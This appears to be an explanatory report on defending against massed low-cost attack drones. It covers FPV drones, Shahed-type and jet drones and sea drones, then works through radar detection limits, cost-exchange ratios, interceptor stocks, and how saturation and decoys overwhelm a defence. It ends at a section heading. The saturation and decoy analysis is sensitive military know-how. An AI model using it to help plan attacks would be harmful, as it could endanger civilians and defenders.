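# Defending against massed low-cost autonomous weapons

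## Cheap attack drones and the task of stopping them

Low-cost autonomous weapons are uncrewed aircraft and boats that carry explosives to a target and are destroyed in the blast. Most of the aircraft cost between a few hundred and a few tens of thousands of dollars each, so armies buy them by the thousand and send many at once. The boats cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, far less than the warships they attack. Russia launches these weapons at Ukrainian cities and power stations, Ukraine launches them at Russian refineries, and Iran and the Houthi movement in Yemen have used them in the Gulf and the Red Sea. Much of the equipment for stopping them dates from a time when the threat was a modest number of expensive aircraft and missiles.

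Most of these weapons have little autonomy. A person steers many of them for the whole flight, and others follow a route set before launch.

### The main classes of attacker

The smallest cheap attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which usually has four rotors and is flown by a pilot wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. Pilots fly it into vehicles, trenches and individual soldiers. By 2025 more than 500 Ukrainian companies were building 4.5 million of them a year, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews with soldiers, engineers and officials. Commands normally reach the drone by radio, which an enemy can jam, so since 2024 the Ukrainian and Russian armies have also flown FPV drones that receive commands through a thin optical fibre that unreels behind them. The weakness of FPV drones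 is their small explosive charge. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, concluded that an FPV strike on a large vehicle more often disables it, at best, than destroys it.

One-way attack drones are small pilotless aeroplanes used against distant, fixed targets. The best known is the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. It is about 3.5 metres long, weighs about 200 kilograms and costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000, according to *Shahed-131 and 136*, a reference page by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes it as mostly foam and plywood, with a 50-horsepower engine as loud as a lawn mower. Crews launch it from a truck or a portable rail with a small rocket that then drops away.

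Jet-powered versions use a small turbojet instead of a propeller. Russia began building one, the Geran-3, in 2025 and has since added the Geran-4 and the larger Geran-5. The defence publisher Janes reports Ukrainian intelligence's figures for the Geran-4. Kyiv Post's *Russia's Jet-Powered Geran-5 Drone Can Fly 600 km/h, Carry 90 kg Warhead* reports that the Geran-5 first flew in combat in early 2026. By August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 3,000 jet drones a month, more than its output of Geran-2s. Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026) links the jets' higher cost and complexity to a fall in total launches, from nearly 7,500 in May to under 5,000 in July.

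Sea drones are low, fast boats that carry explosives. Their operators steer them over satellite links, mostly Starlink. According to Sutton (2025), in *Overview Of Ukrainian Maritime Drones (USVs) Of The Russo-Ukrainian War*, these links made the boats possible, and the boats drove Russia's Black Sea fleet into inactivity in port. In Ukrinform's *MAGURA V5 drones hit 18 Russian vessels in 18 months*, a Ukrainian military intelligence officer explained that the service sent the boats in packs to hit large ships five times or more, rather than trying to build a warhead that could sink a ship with one hit. Janes reports that the other main Ukrainian type, the Sea Baby, has grown much larger over successive versions.

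| Class | Example | Speed | Range | Payload | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | Fibre-optic type | about 60 km/h | 15–25 km, with reports of 40–50 km | a few kg | Molloy; payload from Scientific American |
| One-way attack drone | Shahed-136 (Geran-2) | 180 km/h | 1,000–2,500 km | 20–50 kg | CSIS |
| Jet-powered | Geran-4 | 500 km/h | 450 km | 50 or 90 kg | Janes |
| Jet-powered | Geran-5 | 600 km/h | about 1,000 km | 90 kg | Kyiv Post |
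| Sea drone | Magura V5 | 80 km/h | 800 km | 250 kg | Ukrinform |
| Sea drone | Sea Baby, later versions | 90 km/h (original version) | 1,500 km | up to 2,000 kg | Janes |

### How much the weapons do by themselves

A pilot flies the typical FPV drone or sea drone from launch to impact. A Shahed has no pilot and only follows a list of waypoints (latitude, longitude, altitude) loaded by its crew, using satellite navigation and a motion sensor. It usually can't send information back or receive a new course in flight, although Russia has reportedly fitted some with communication equipment.

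The big change since 2025 is that machine vision, software that recognises objects in a camera image, can now keep track of a target and steer the drone into it after jamming has cut off the pilot. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that, according to the developers of Russia's Tyuvik light attack drone, an operator chooses the target and the drone then completes the strike alone. Trench Art reports that Ukrainian units adopted such guidance on a large scale for FPV drones in 2025 and for longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

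Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, combined remote piloting with autonomous targeting. Ukrainian agents had trucks driven to the edge of Russian air bases, where 117 quadcopters, each carrying a little over 3 kilograms of payload, took off from sheds on the truck beds. Remote pilots flew them towards parked bombers. Where the signal lagged or failed, software trained on pictures of those bombers took over and aimed for their vulnerable points. Ukraine's security service claimed 41 aircraft hit, while conservative counts put the number of bombers destroyed at a dozen or more.

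Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target with no operator. She also reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance. Autonomous guidance can mean anything from navigating without satellites to choosing what to hit, so the strike alone is weak evidence that machines picked the targets. Defenders cannot stop a weapon by jamming its radio link if it doesn't need one.

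### Massed attacks and swarms

The term "swarm" is more useful when limited to drones that share information and adjust to one another, though journalists and manufacturers apply it to almost any large group of drones. The more than 100 drones that Iran sent towards Israel in June 2025 were a massed attack, because no drone reacted to what happened to the others. The attack pressured the defenders through numbers alone, filling their screens with identical radar echoes that they had to sort.

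In *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, Bates and Quick (2025) compare two imaginary forces of 500 drones to show how a true swarm differs from a mass of drones. The Blue drones fly in perfect formation under one operator, and each picks a nearby enemy to attack. The Red drones share a common picture of the battle over short-range links and assign one drone to each target. Blue wastes drones on targets that other drones have already taken, and it can't keep fighting as a group if the enemy cuts off the operator. Red has neither problem. Bates and Quick found no true swarm anywhere, but their definition is strict, and Bates runs a company that sells the kind of software they say is missing.

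*The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, describes the present state as one operator directing as many as 100 vehicles, where a 2007 study had expected a limit of five. It finds no swarming on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. However, Ukrainian squads use software from the company Swarmer that lets a few drones coordinate which attacks first and when, after a person has set the target. One officer's unit had used it more than 100 times, according to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*. These groups appear to be real but very small swarms. The large Russian salvos are still massed attacks rather than swarms, and RUSI mentions evidence that salvos of hundreds are less efficient than smaller ones when there is no software to plan them.

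### The steps of an engagement

A defender, whether a machine-gun crew or a missile battery, has to detect an attack drone, identify it, decide how to respond, engage it, and check the result. All of this has to happen between detection and impact.

Radar detects low-flying drones only when they are close, because its waves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth curves away beneath them. The maximum detection range in kilometres is approximately 4.1 × (√*h* + √*t*), where *h* and *t* are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. A radar on a 10-metre mast can detect a drone flying at 50 metres from about 42 kilometres away, about 14 minutes before a Shahed would reach the radar. The same radar can detect a sea drone that stands 60 centimetres above the water from about 16 kilometres. Hills, trees and buildings shorten these distances, often by a lot.

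Attack drones are also hard to detect because they are small. Detection range varies with the fourth root of a target's radar cross-section, so a drone with a hundredth of an aircraft's cross-section is detected at about a third of the distance. Foam and plywood reflect little, and Russia and Iran have used wing materials that probably scatter the radar waves further. Low speed makes detection harder too, because radar operators filter out slow echoes to remove birds and road traffic, and this can also remove an FPV drone flying at 60 km/h. Every later step in stopping a drone depends on detecting it. Molloy notes that cheap interceptor drones lose most of their value without radar, since their pilots cannot find a distant target in darkness or fog.

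Defenders have to distinguish strike drones from decoys and friendly drones. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports that Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest were decoys. A crew that cannot tell them apart has to fire at every one. Near the front, identification is harder still because thousands of the drones overhead are friendly.

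Defenders must then decide which weapon to use before the target flies out of range. A drone at 180 km/h crosses 10 kilometres of sky in 200 seconds, and one at 500 km/h does so in 72. ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026) describes a night that two Associated Press reporters spent with a gun crew outside Kyiv. Its commander, Volodymyr Serdiuk, said of jet drones, "It's like chasing a pig in the forest." He watches a tablet on which a circle marks his patch of sky. A red marker races across it and somebody shouts, but by the time he looks up, the drone is passing out of reach.

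Hitting a small moving object is hard even at close quarters. A rifle bullet needs around 0.4 seconds to travel 300 metres, and in that time an FPV drone at 60 km/h moves almost 7 metres, many times its own width. One of the soldiers Molloy interviewed called the shot nearly impossible and said there was now huge demand for hunting shotguns. Jet-powered drones fly too high and too fast for Serdiuk's heavy machine guns. The fastest Ukrainian interceptor drones usually reach 300 to 400 km/h, so they cannot catch a target flying at 500 km/h from behind. The crew must already be close to the target's path and launch ahead of it.

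After firing, a crew needs to check whether it has destroyed the drone. After Serdiuk's drone had passed, a flash appeared several kilometres away. Official channels attributed the blast to the Russian drone, while witnesses at the site thought it came from a Ukrainian rocket. A crew in that position does not know whether to fire again. A wrong guess either wastes an interceptor or lets the drone through.

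Even so, most drones do not get through. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said his country shot down 80 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones and at least 95 per cent of its propeller drones in early December 2026 (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

### Layered defence

Results like that require several kinds of defence in sequence, each facing only what the one before it missed. Commanders use fighter aircraft and long-range missiles, interceptor drones, jamming, and mobile gun teams, with nets, shelters and decoys on the ground for whatever remains. If 500 drones meet three layers that each stop 70 per cent of what reaches them, the first lets 150 through, the second 45 and the third about 13. But if the first layer consists of cheap interceptor drones and the attacker switches to jets that outrun them, the other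 two layers, with their costly missiles, face all 500, and 45 reach their targets. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, says the jets are dangerous because they threaten the cheap layer that keeps the rest affordable. The example also assumes that each layer stops 70 per cent however many drones arrive, which is true only until it runs short of time or ammunition.

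### How precision became cheap

Forty years ago, only an expensive weapon could hit a chosen building from hundreds of kilometres away. That changed mostly because parts that civilian industry makes for other purposes became cheaper. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, gives the example of satellite navigation. The US Army's portable receiver of 1980 cost as much, in today's money, as the median house in Mississippi. A receiver now costs 0.13 per cent of that, about as much as a toaster, and weighs less than a pair of playing cards.

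Until about 2015, RUSI explains, drones could not carry enough computing power to process what their cameras recorded; then Nvidia released a small module, the TX1, that could do it on board. Such chips and cameras are now cheap enough for armies to treat as expendable. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) identifies Nvidia's civilian Jetson Orin modules in several Russian strike weapons, and Kryzhanivska reports others that run on a hobbyist's computer board costing about $100. Optical fibre also became cheaper. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that a 500-metre spool cost $1,000 in 2022, which made fibre-guided drones pointless until production grew.

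Davis calculates that for the price of one Javelin, the US Army's guided anti-tank missile, an army can build more than 130 FPV drones. Even if only one in ten hits, that is 13 hits. The comparison somewhat overstates the drone's advantage, since its charge is smaller and each one needs a skilled pilot, but the gap is wide enough that the drone would still come out ahead after a large correction.

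Defenders can buy the same parts as attackers. Molloy puts the cost of an interceptor drone at $1,000 to $5,000, compared with hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars for an air defence missile. It is therefore an open question whether defences can grow as fast as attacks at a price defenders can afford. The other large question is how states will behave towards one another if they cannot, both in a crisis and in the years before one, when each knows that the other can send more weapons than it can afford to stop.

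## How the cost-exchange ratio is worked out and what it leaves out

Most arguments about whether defence can keep pace with cheap drones centre on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop one attacking weapon divided by what that weapon cost the attacker. When the ratio is above 1, the defender spends more than the attacker. Press reports tend to divide the price of one missile by the price of one drone, which is correct only if every missile hits and the radar and crew needed to fire it cost nothing.

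### The formula

Suppose an interceptor costs *c* and has a kill probability *p*, the chance that one shot destroys its target. If the crew fires once, checks the result and fires again after a miss, it needs 1/*p* shots per kill on average: one if *p* is 1, two if *p* is a half, five if *p* is a fifth. A kill therefore costs *c*/*p*. Dividing that by the attacker's price *a* gives the ratio:

cost-exchange ratio = (*c* / *p*) / *a*

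If a Shahed-136 costs $35,000, a Patriot PAC-3 MSE, the missile that the US Army relies on against ballistic missiles, costs $4 million, and every shot kills, the cost-exchange ratio is 4,000,000 / 35,000, or about 114 to 1. The $4 million price is, if anything, slightly low, since the army's 2027 budget request works out at about $4.4 million per missile, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Seeks 2,798 Patriot PAC-3 MSE Interceptors*.

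Molloy puts the price of an interceptor drone at $1,000 to $5,000. If interceptors costing $2,500 replace the Patriot and half of them hit, a kill costs $5,000 and the ratio is 0.14, or 1 to 7. Defence Blog's *What Ukraine's drones really cost* reports a price of $5,000 apiece for newer fixed-wing interceptors, which gives a ratio of 0.29 at the same hit rate. A $2,500 interceptor breaks even if one in 14 hits, while a Patriot can't break even at any kill probability because it costs more than its target.

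Crews often have no time to check the result of one shot before firing the next. US protocol calls for at least two missiles per target, according to Oman Observer's *How Iran’s low-tech drones have cost the US* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. This wastes a missile whenever the first would have been enough. If each Patriot has a kill probability of 0.8, firing one at a time uses 1.25 missiles per kill on average. Firing in pairs uses 2.08, which raises the cost-exchange ratio from 143 to 238. RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War* mentions eight Patriots fired at a single drone in the Gulf in March 2026, at a total cost of $32 million, or more than 900 times the price of the drone.

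Other weapons fall between these extremes. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS* (2026) gives about $1 million for the AMRAAM air-to-air missile, $500,000 for the shorter-range AIM-9, and $35,000 for the APKWS, an unguided rocket with a laser-guidance kit added. The $15,000 to $20,000 often quoted for the APKWS covers only the kit, not the rocket motor and warhead, so using that figure roughly halves the ratio.

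### Radars and crews

The ratios so far include only the cost of the interceptors and the weapons they destroy. The defender also has to pay for radar, software, launch vehicles, and the crew's wages and training. Suppose these add $20,000 to each kill. A kill by the interceptor drone now costs $25,000, and the ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.71, which still favours the defender, but by much less. Adding the same $20,000 to the Patriot raises its ratio only from 114 to 115. Overheads barely change the ratio for expensive missiles, but they can determine whether a cheap interceptor costs less than its target. A very favourable ratio for a cheap interceptor therefore deserves more suspicion than a very unfavourable one for a Patriot.

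The $20,000 also depends on how many drones come. If a region's radars and crews cost $20 million a year and stop 1,000 drones, the overhead is $20,000 per kill. If they stop 10,000, the overhead falls to $2,000 and the ratio is 0.2. If they stop only 100, it rises to $200,000 and the ratio is nearly 6, with the same interceptors and crews. For fighter aircraft, much of the extra cost recurs on every sortie. RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran’s Drones Carries Warnings for the UK* notes that an F-15 costs tens of thousands of dollars an hour to fly, in addition to the $500,000 missile it fires.

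### What a Shahed costs

The attacker's price is the denominator of the ratio, and nobody outside the factories knows it. The $35,000 figure comes from CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*, which draws on three estimates: $20,000 to $30,000 from an Israeli missile expert, $50,000 from Forbes Ukraine, and about $80,000 from a British analyst who had examined the parts of a captured drone. The paper uses the midpoint between the lowest figure, $20,000, and the widely cited $50,000. All three estimates date from early in the war.

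Estimates based on what Russia paid Iran are much higher. In February 2024 a hacking group published what it said were files from an Iranian front company. The War Zone's *What Does A Shahed-136 Really Cost?* reports that Iran first asked for $375,000 a drone, then settled on $193,000 each for 6,000 or $290,000 each for 2,000. Defense One (2024) describes the payment as a fee for licences and components, and it also covered technology, equipment and software. The same files project a cost of $48,800 for a drone built in Russia with few Iranian parts, or $165,500 including the production line and other investment. The War Zone could not confirm that the files were authentic, though a Ukrainian drone manufacturer it consulted thought the prices plausible.

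The gap between $48,800 and $165,500 per drone raises the same problem for the attacker's costs as radars and crews do for the defender's. If the whole gap is fixed cost, the investment came to about $700 million, which is almost $117,000 per drone over 6,000 drones and less than $12,000 over 60,000. A ratio that includes the defender's radars should also include the attacker's factory. At $25,000 a kill against a $165,500 drone, the ratio falls back to 0.15.

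Exchange rates also affect the dollar cost. Militarnyi's *The cost of Shahed-136 for Russia has been reported* gives the negotiated price as 12 million roubles, or $193,000, which implies about 62 roubles to the dollar. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's purchase price for Iranian Shahed-136 drones revealed* (2024) gives the planned Russian cost as 4.4 million roubles, or $48,800, which implies about 90. At the earlier rate, 4.4 million roubles would be about $71,000.

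The lowest estimate is about $4,000, for a Shahed drone made in Iran. It comes from Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026) and rests on a second-hand figure of six billion rials, which a single unnamed academic in Tehran got by asking around. The article also makes a better argument. LUCAS, the US military's copy of the Shahed, costs $35,000, and Iran presumably pays less because its labour is much cheaper and its design is plainer. To guess how much less, the article compares two similar 75-horsepower tractors, an American one that costs about $35,000 to make and an Iranian one that costs about $7,000. Applying the same five-to-one ratio to LUCAS gives $7,000 for the Shahed.

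The two Iranian figures are closer than they look because they use different exchange rates. The tractor figure uses the early 2025 rate of about 970,000 rials to the dollar, and the drone figure uses about 1.5 million. At the tractor's rate, the drone's six billion rials is about $6,200. But a tractor is mostly metal and labour, while a drone contains electronics that Iran has to import at world prices, so five to one is probably too generous.

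On the other side, Ukrainian manufacturers think even $20,000 is too low. The War Zone quotes one who says 50-horsepower engines rarely sell for under $10,000, and it found a Chinese company advertising the Shahed's engine for $13,580. But that is a retail price, and a state that casts its own engines doesn't pay it. Russia has also left out the engine's starter and flywheel. Ukrainian military intelligence told CNN that a Russian-built drone cost about $70,000 in 2025, down from $200,000 in 2022, according to UNN's *Russia wants to produce over 6,000 "Shaheds" per month*. Khomenko's *From $300K to $70K* reports that Ukrainian analysts think $50,000 to $70,000 is realistic. Khomenko writes for a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, but the FP-1, a Ukrainian long-range drone of the same general kind, reportedly costs $55,000, which makes the estimate easier to believe. Iranian-built drones probably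 cost well under $35,000, though how far under is unknown.

How much does the dispute matter? The table assumes that every missile or rocket kills and that half of the interceptor drones do.

| Weapon and cost per kill | Shahed at $4,000 | Shahed at $35,000 | Shahed at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE, $4 million | 1,000 | 114 | 80 |
| AMRAAM, $1 million | 250 | 29 | 20 |
| AIM-9, $500,000 | 125 | 14 | 10 |
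| APKWS rocket, $35,000 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Interceptor drone with overheads, $25,000 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Interceptor drone alone, $5,000 | 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.1 |

The dispute over the drone's price makes little difference for the Patriot, whose cost-exchange ratio is unfavorable even at 80 to 1. It matters for the cheap interceptors at the bottom of the table, which are supposed to solve the problem. Their ratio is clearly favorable against a $50,000 drone but unfavorable against a $4,000 one.

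The attacker's price also changes in response to the defence. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes several upgrades that Russia developed in parallel: satellite antennas with 16 elements instead of four to resist Ukrainian jamming, modems and cameras, and jet engines to outrun interceptors. Each addition costs money, so a cheap defence can improve its ratio by forcing the attacker to build a more expensive drone. This uncertainty makes it harder to turn the ratio into a rule of policy, as the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze did for missile defence in the 1980s. Costlow (2022) points out in *A Curious Criterion* that such a rule assumes the adversary knows the true figure.

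### Decoys, misses and jamming

The formula covers the cost of one drone shot down by one defender. Real attacks also include drones that would never have hit anything, which changes the costs for both sides.

Decoys make the ratio worse. Kyiv Independent's *How much does a Russian drone attack on Ukraine cost?* (2025) puts a complete decoy in the low thousands of dollars, with an engine sold online for $350 to $500. At an assumed $3,000, a decoy costs less than even the $5,000 interceptor drone used to destroy it. If the defender uses a Patriot, the ratio is over 1,300. A defender who can tell decoys apart can let them fly on, so spending on better identification may improve the ratio more than a cheaper interceptor would.

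The attacker also pays for drones that fail. CSIS found that about 90 per cent of the Shaheds launched at Ukraine up to the end of 2024 failed to reach their targets, so Russia spent about $350,000 for each target it hit. Russia's cheapest missile per target hit, the Kh-22, cost about $1 million, though it carries some 20 times as much explosive as a Shahed. If 95 per cent of Shaheds failed, the figure Drapatyi gave for propeller drones in December 2026, each hit would cost $700,000. But the CSIS data did not separate Shaheds from decoys. If 40 of every 100 launches were $3,000 decoys, roughly the share that Anokhin counted a year later, the cost per hit at the 90 per cent failure rate would fall to $222,000.

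Jamming lowers the defender's costs because it stops drones without using up interceptors. A Ukrainian air force official said in early 2026 that jamming neutralised nearly half of the Gerans on some nights. Suppose jamming sends 50 of 100 Shaheds astray and interceptor drones destroy the other 50. The defender has spent $250,000 on interceptors against an attack worth $3.5 million, a ratio of 0.07 before counting the cost of the jammers. The saving depends on crews knowing which drones have gone astray, so that they don't fire interceptors at them.

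### Whether a shot is worth firing

A commander deciding whether to fire at a drone has to compare the cost of the shot with the damage it is likely to prevent. Suppose the drone will hit its target with probability *q* if nobody stops it, and will then do damage worth *D*. A shot that costs *c* and kills with probability *p* prevents *p* × *q* × *D* of damage on average, so it is worth firing if that is more than *c*. The price of the drone doesn't affect this comparison. A $4 million missile is worth its price if it saves a $100 million generator, whether the drone cost $4,000 or $400,000, but not if the drone is heading for a field.

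*Calculating The True Value of Air Defence* (Shiffer, 2024) compares the cost of interceptors used in the Red Sea with the value of the shipping they protect. On 9 January 2024 American and British forces fired about $17 million worth of missiles to stop 24 Houthi missiles and drones. Later that month a Houthi attack set fire to the tanker *Marlin Luanda*, which with its cargo was worth about $120 million, or seven times as much. (Shiffer gives the ratio as 9.4, which looks like a mistake.) At these values, the missiles fired on 9 January were worth their cost if the 24 weapons would otherwise have had more than a 14 per cent chance of destroying one such tanker. That seems easy to believe, even though the *Marlin Luanda* itself did not sink.

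Shiffer then compares the $17 million with the $10 billion a day that a closed Suez Canal might cost the world economy. This comparison is much less convincing because, by Shiffer's own account, more than 55 per cent of the shipping had already diverted around Africa while the navies were firing. The missiles were therefore not preventing most of that loss, if any.

Defending an expensive military target can be worth the cost even when the chance of losing it is small. Early in the 2026 war, Iranian attacks damaged a radar in Qatar worth nearly $1.1 billion. Firing two Patriots, at a total cost of $8 million, would have been worthwhile if the chance of losing the radar was above 0.7 per cent. Some losses also cannot be priced. In reply to critics who cite the cost-exchange ratio, a commentary in the Washington Times (2026) points to Tower 22, the American outpost in Jordan where one drone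 killed three soldiers in January 2024.

Commanders also can't always pick a cheaper weapon. In CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, Wes Rumbaugh explains that a warship has only the missiles loaded in port, which the navy chooses for the hardest threat the ship might meet. Short-range missiles are cheaper but protect only the ship itself, not the merchant vessels around it. The destroyer USS *Gravely* once used its cheap rapid-fire gun against a cruise missile, but by then the missile was within a mile of the ship, which is worth about $2 billion.

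### Who runs out first

A defender can lose even if every shot is worth firing, because the calculation for one shot ignores later attacks. Over repeated attacks, the cost-exchange ratio and each side's budget matter. An attacker with budget *A* can buy *A*/*a* drones, where *a* is the cost per drone. A defender with budget *B* can pay for *B*/*k* kills, where *k* is the cost per kill. The defender's money runs out first if the cost-exchange ratio, *k*/*a*, is larger than *B*/*A*.

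A defender can afford a cost-exchange ratio of 10 if its budget is 20 times the attacker's, but not if the budgets are equal. A billion dollars buys an attacker about 28,600 Shaheds at $35,000 each. Stopping each one with a single Patriot would cost $114 billion, which is more than any country's air-defence budget. Stopping them with interceptor drones at $5,000 a kill would cost $143 million, before overheads.

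Outside the Beltway's *The Logistics of Massive Air Defense* quotes the analyst Kelly Grieco's estimate for the United Arab Emirates early in the 2026 war. Iran sent 541 Shaheds, worth $11 million to $27 million in total, and the Emirates shot down 506 at $500,000 to $1.5 million each. Grieco concluded that the Emirates spent roughly $20 to $28 for every dollar Iran spent on drones. That range is too narrow because it pairs the low estimate for one side with the low estimate for the other, and high with high. Pairing low with high gives ratios from about 9 to about 70. Even a ratio of 9 would be a burden in a long war, but the Emirates are rich and these were only the war's opening days.

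A defender with enough money can still run out of interceptors, because missiles take time to build. If a defender starts with a stock *S*, fires *m* interceptors at each of *n* drones a day, and receives *r* new interceptors a day, the stock lasts *S* / (*mn* − *r*) days. In March 2026, after the first few days, Iran was still sending about 94 drones a day, according to RUSI. Firing two Patriots at each would use 188 a day. By July 2026 the US had fewer than 1,000 left, according to CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, and at that rate they would last at most a little over five days. A month's production, 48 in the CSIS study of Russian strikes, would last about six hours. The 94 drones would cost Iran $3.3 million a day. No commander would use Patriots this way for long, which is why the cheaper layers of defense matter so much.

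Tom Karako, who directs missile defence research at CSIS, told the New York Times, "What scares me is that we will run out of these things." He worried more about the time it takes to replace them than about the expense. Angelica Evans of the Institute for the Study of War would similarly judge a Russian raid by comparing the number of weapons launched with the number Russia can build, rather than by its dollar value. In May 2025 Russia launched 903 drones, including decoys, over three nights. Building about 100 Shaheds a day, it could replace them in little more than a week.

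Rushing production raises the price of munitions. RUSI reports that the US Navy needed more than $2 billion to replace $1 billion of munitions used in the Red Sea. If that holds generally, the formula should use the replacement price, and every missile ratio in the table doubles. Cheap weapons have bottlenecks too. RUSI counted about 509,500 gun rounds, worth only $25 million, fired in 16 days of the Iran war. Replacing them takes almost four tonnes of tungsten, a metal whose production China dominates, and explosives from the same American plants that supply the missile factories. Interceptor drones need trained pilots, and Ukraine is short of them.

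A Patriot interceptor's $4 million price doesn't reflect how scarce interceptors are. When stocks are low, firing one may leave defenders unable to stop a later attack. In July 2026, Iran attacked an American base in Jordan with drones and ballistic missiles on five consecutive days, using up the defenders' Patriots. On the fifth day, a missile got through and killed three soldiers, according to *How Iran Adapted Its Attacks as U.S. War Munitions Dwindled* (Schmitt and Cooper, 2026).

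The overall cost-exchange ratio averages across all of a defender's weapons, so it can stay favourable while one type runs out. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* judges that Ukraine has kept its overall ratio favourable while depleting the expensive interceptors it gets from the West.

### What air defence deters

Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defence officer writing for the Modern War Institute, objects that the cost-exchange ratio misses most of what a Patriot does. Enemies don't send crewed bombers over American bases because they expect to lose them, so they have to fire from far away, with more expensive weapons and poorer reconnaissance. The ratio leaves out this effect because it counts only the weapons used in an attack. "You buy it for the aircraft it prevents from ever coming near," Mitchell writes. He also credits a Ukrainian Patriot crew with shooting down a Russian A-50 radar aircraft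 worth $350 million, the price of nearly 90 Patriot missiles, and says that no cheaper munition could have made that shot.

Deterring bombers is a good reason to own Patriots, but it doesn't justify firing them at drones, because only a loaded launcher keeps bombers away. Each missile fired at a $35,000 drone leaves one fewer to deter with, whatever the missiles have deterred in the past. Mitchell largely accepts this. He agrees that using a PAC-3 on a $500 drone is unsustainable, and he wants more cheap interceptors to preserve the expensive ones. But he worries that officials used to thinking in cost ratios will fund the cheap interceptors by cutting the missiles that stop ballistic attacks, against which there is no cheap defense.

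The value of the Patriots' deterrent effect is hard to measure, because nobody can count the bombers that stayed at home or be sure why they did. It also depends on the enemy's other weapons. An air force that can send hundreds of drones has less need to risk a crew, and Patriots do little to deter it from sending drones it expects to lose anyway. But a Shahed carries 50 kilograms of explosive while a bomber carries tonnes, so removing the Patriots would still expose a country to much heavier attack.

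## How large numbers overwhelm a defence

A well-funded defence with full launchers can still fail if too many weapons arrive at once. Each gun or missile battery needs some seconds to deal with one target before it can turn to the next, and the attackers stay within its reach for a few minutes at most. A saturation attack sends more weapons than the defence can engage in that time.

### Counting the engagements

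Suppose a defence has four firing channels, where a channel is everything needed to engage one target at a time, such as a gun with its crew or a radar guiding one missile. If each engagement lasts 15 seconds, from choosing the target to checking the result, and the drones are in range for 180 seconds, one channel can complete 180 / 15 = 12 engagements, and four channels can complete 48.

Now suppose 60 drones arrive together and each shot has a kill probability of 0.8. The defence has time to shoot only once at 48 of them, and destroys an average of 48 × 0.8, or about 38. About 22 get through, including 12 that were never shot at and about ten that survived a shot. If each shot succeeds or fails independently of the others, between 16 and 27 drones will get through in about 19 attacks out of 20.

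The same defence lets almost nothing through when 30 drones attack, because it shoots at all 30, misses about six, and has 18 engagements left to try again. It needs 1.25 engagements per kill on average, so it can destroy at most about 38 drones. Leakage is close to zero until the attack reaches that size, after which every extra drone gets through. Doubling the attack from 60 drones to 120 nearly quadruples the number that get through, from 22 to 82. A commander who has stopped 30 drones a night for a month therefore has very little evidence of how the defence would perform against 60.

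Each row of this table changes one thing about the example and keeps the 60 drones.

| Change | Engagements | Destroyed | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 38 | 22 |
| A fifth channel | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| 240 seconds in range instead of 180 | 64 | 51 | 9 |
| 10 seconds per engagement instead of 15 | 72 | 58 | 2 |
| Every shot kills | 48 | 48 | 12 |
| Two missiles together at each target | 48 | 46 | 14 |
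| Two missiles at each target, one after the other | 48 | 23 | 37 |
| Only 32 interceptors loaded | 32 | 26 | 34 |
| Drones at 500 km/h instead of 180 | 16 | 13 | 47 |

An extra channel buys 12 more engagements, or about ten more kills. Six channels would let about two drones through and seven almost none.

More time in range works just as well. At a Shahed's 180 km/h, 180 seconds is 9 kilometres of flight, so a defence that can reach 3 kilometres further gains a third more engagements from the same guns. Defending in depth adds far more time. A Shahed crossing 400 kilometres of defended country takes more than two hours, and crews all along the route can engage it. This helps explain how Ukraine can stop more than nine-tenths of the propeller drones in raids of several hundred.

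The attacker can shorten the available time again by using faster drones. Against jet drones flying at 500 km/h, each channel has time for only four engagements. The attacker also benefits if its drones arrive together. If the 60 propeller drones entered the defended zone over two minutes, the defence would have 300 seconds, enough for 80 engagements, which is more than the 75 it needs on average to destroy them all.

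Firing two missiles together at each target raises the chance of a kill from 0.8 to 0.96, but it stops only about eight more drones and uses 48 more missiles. If the channel has to guide the two missiles one after the other, the second shot takes time away from drones the defence hasn't shot at yet, and more get through than if it had fired once at each. A saturated defence should therefore fire once at every drone before firing a second shot at any of them. Better aim can't solve the problem either, because 12 drones get through even if every shot kills.

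Decoys use up engagements as well as money. Suppose 24 of the 60 drones are decoys, about the share that Anokhin counted in December 2025. If the defence can't tell decoys from armed drones, 22 drones get through as before, and about 13 of them carry explosives. If it can, it has only 36 targets, which take 45 of its 48 engagements, so almost no armed drone gets through. In this example, good identification helps as much as three more channels would.

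### Lanchester's square law

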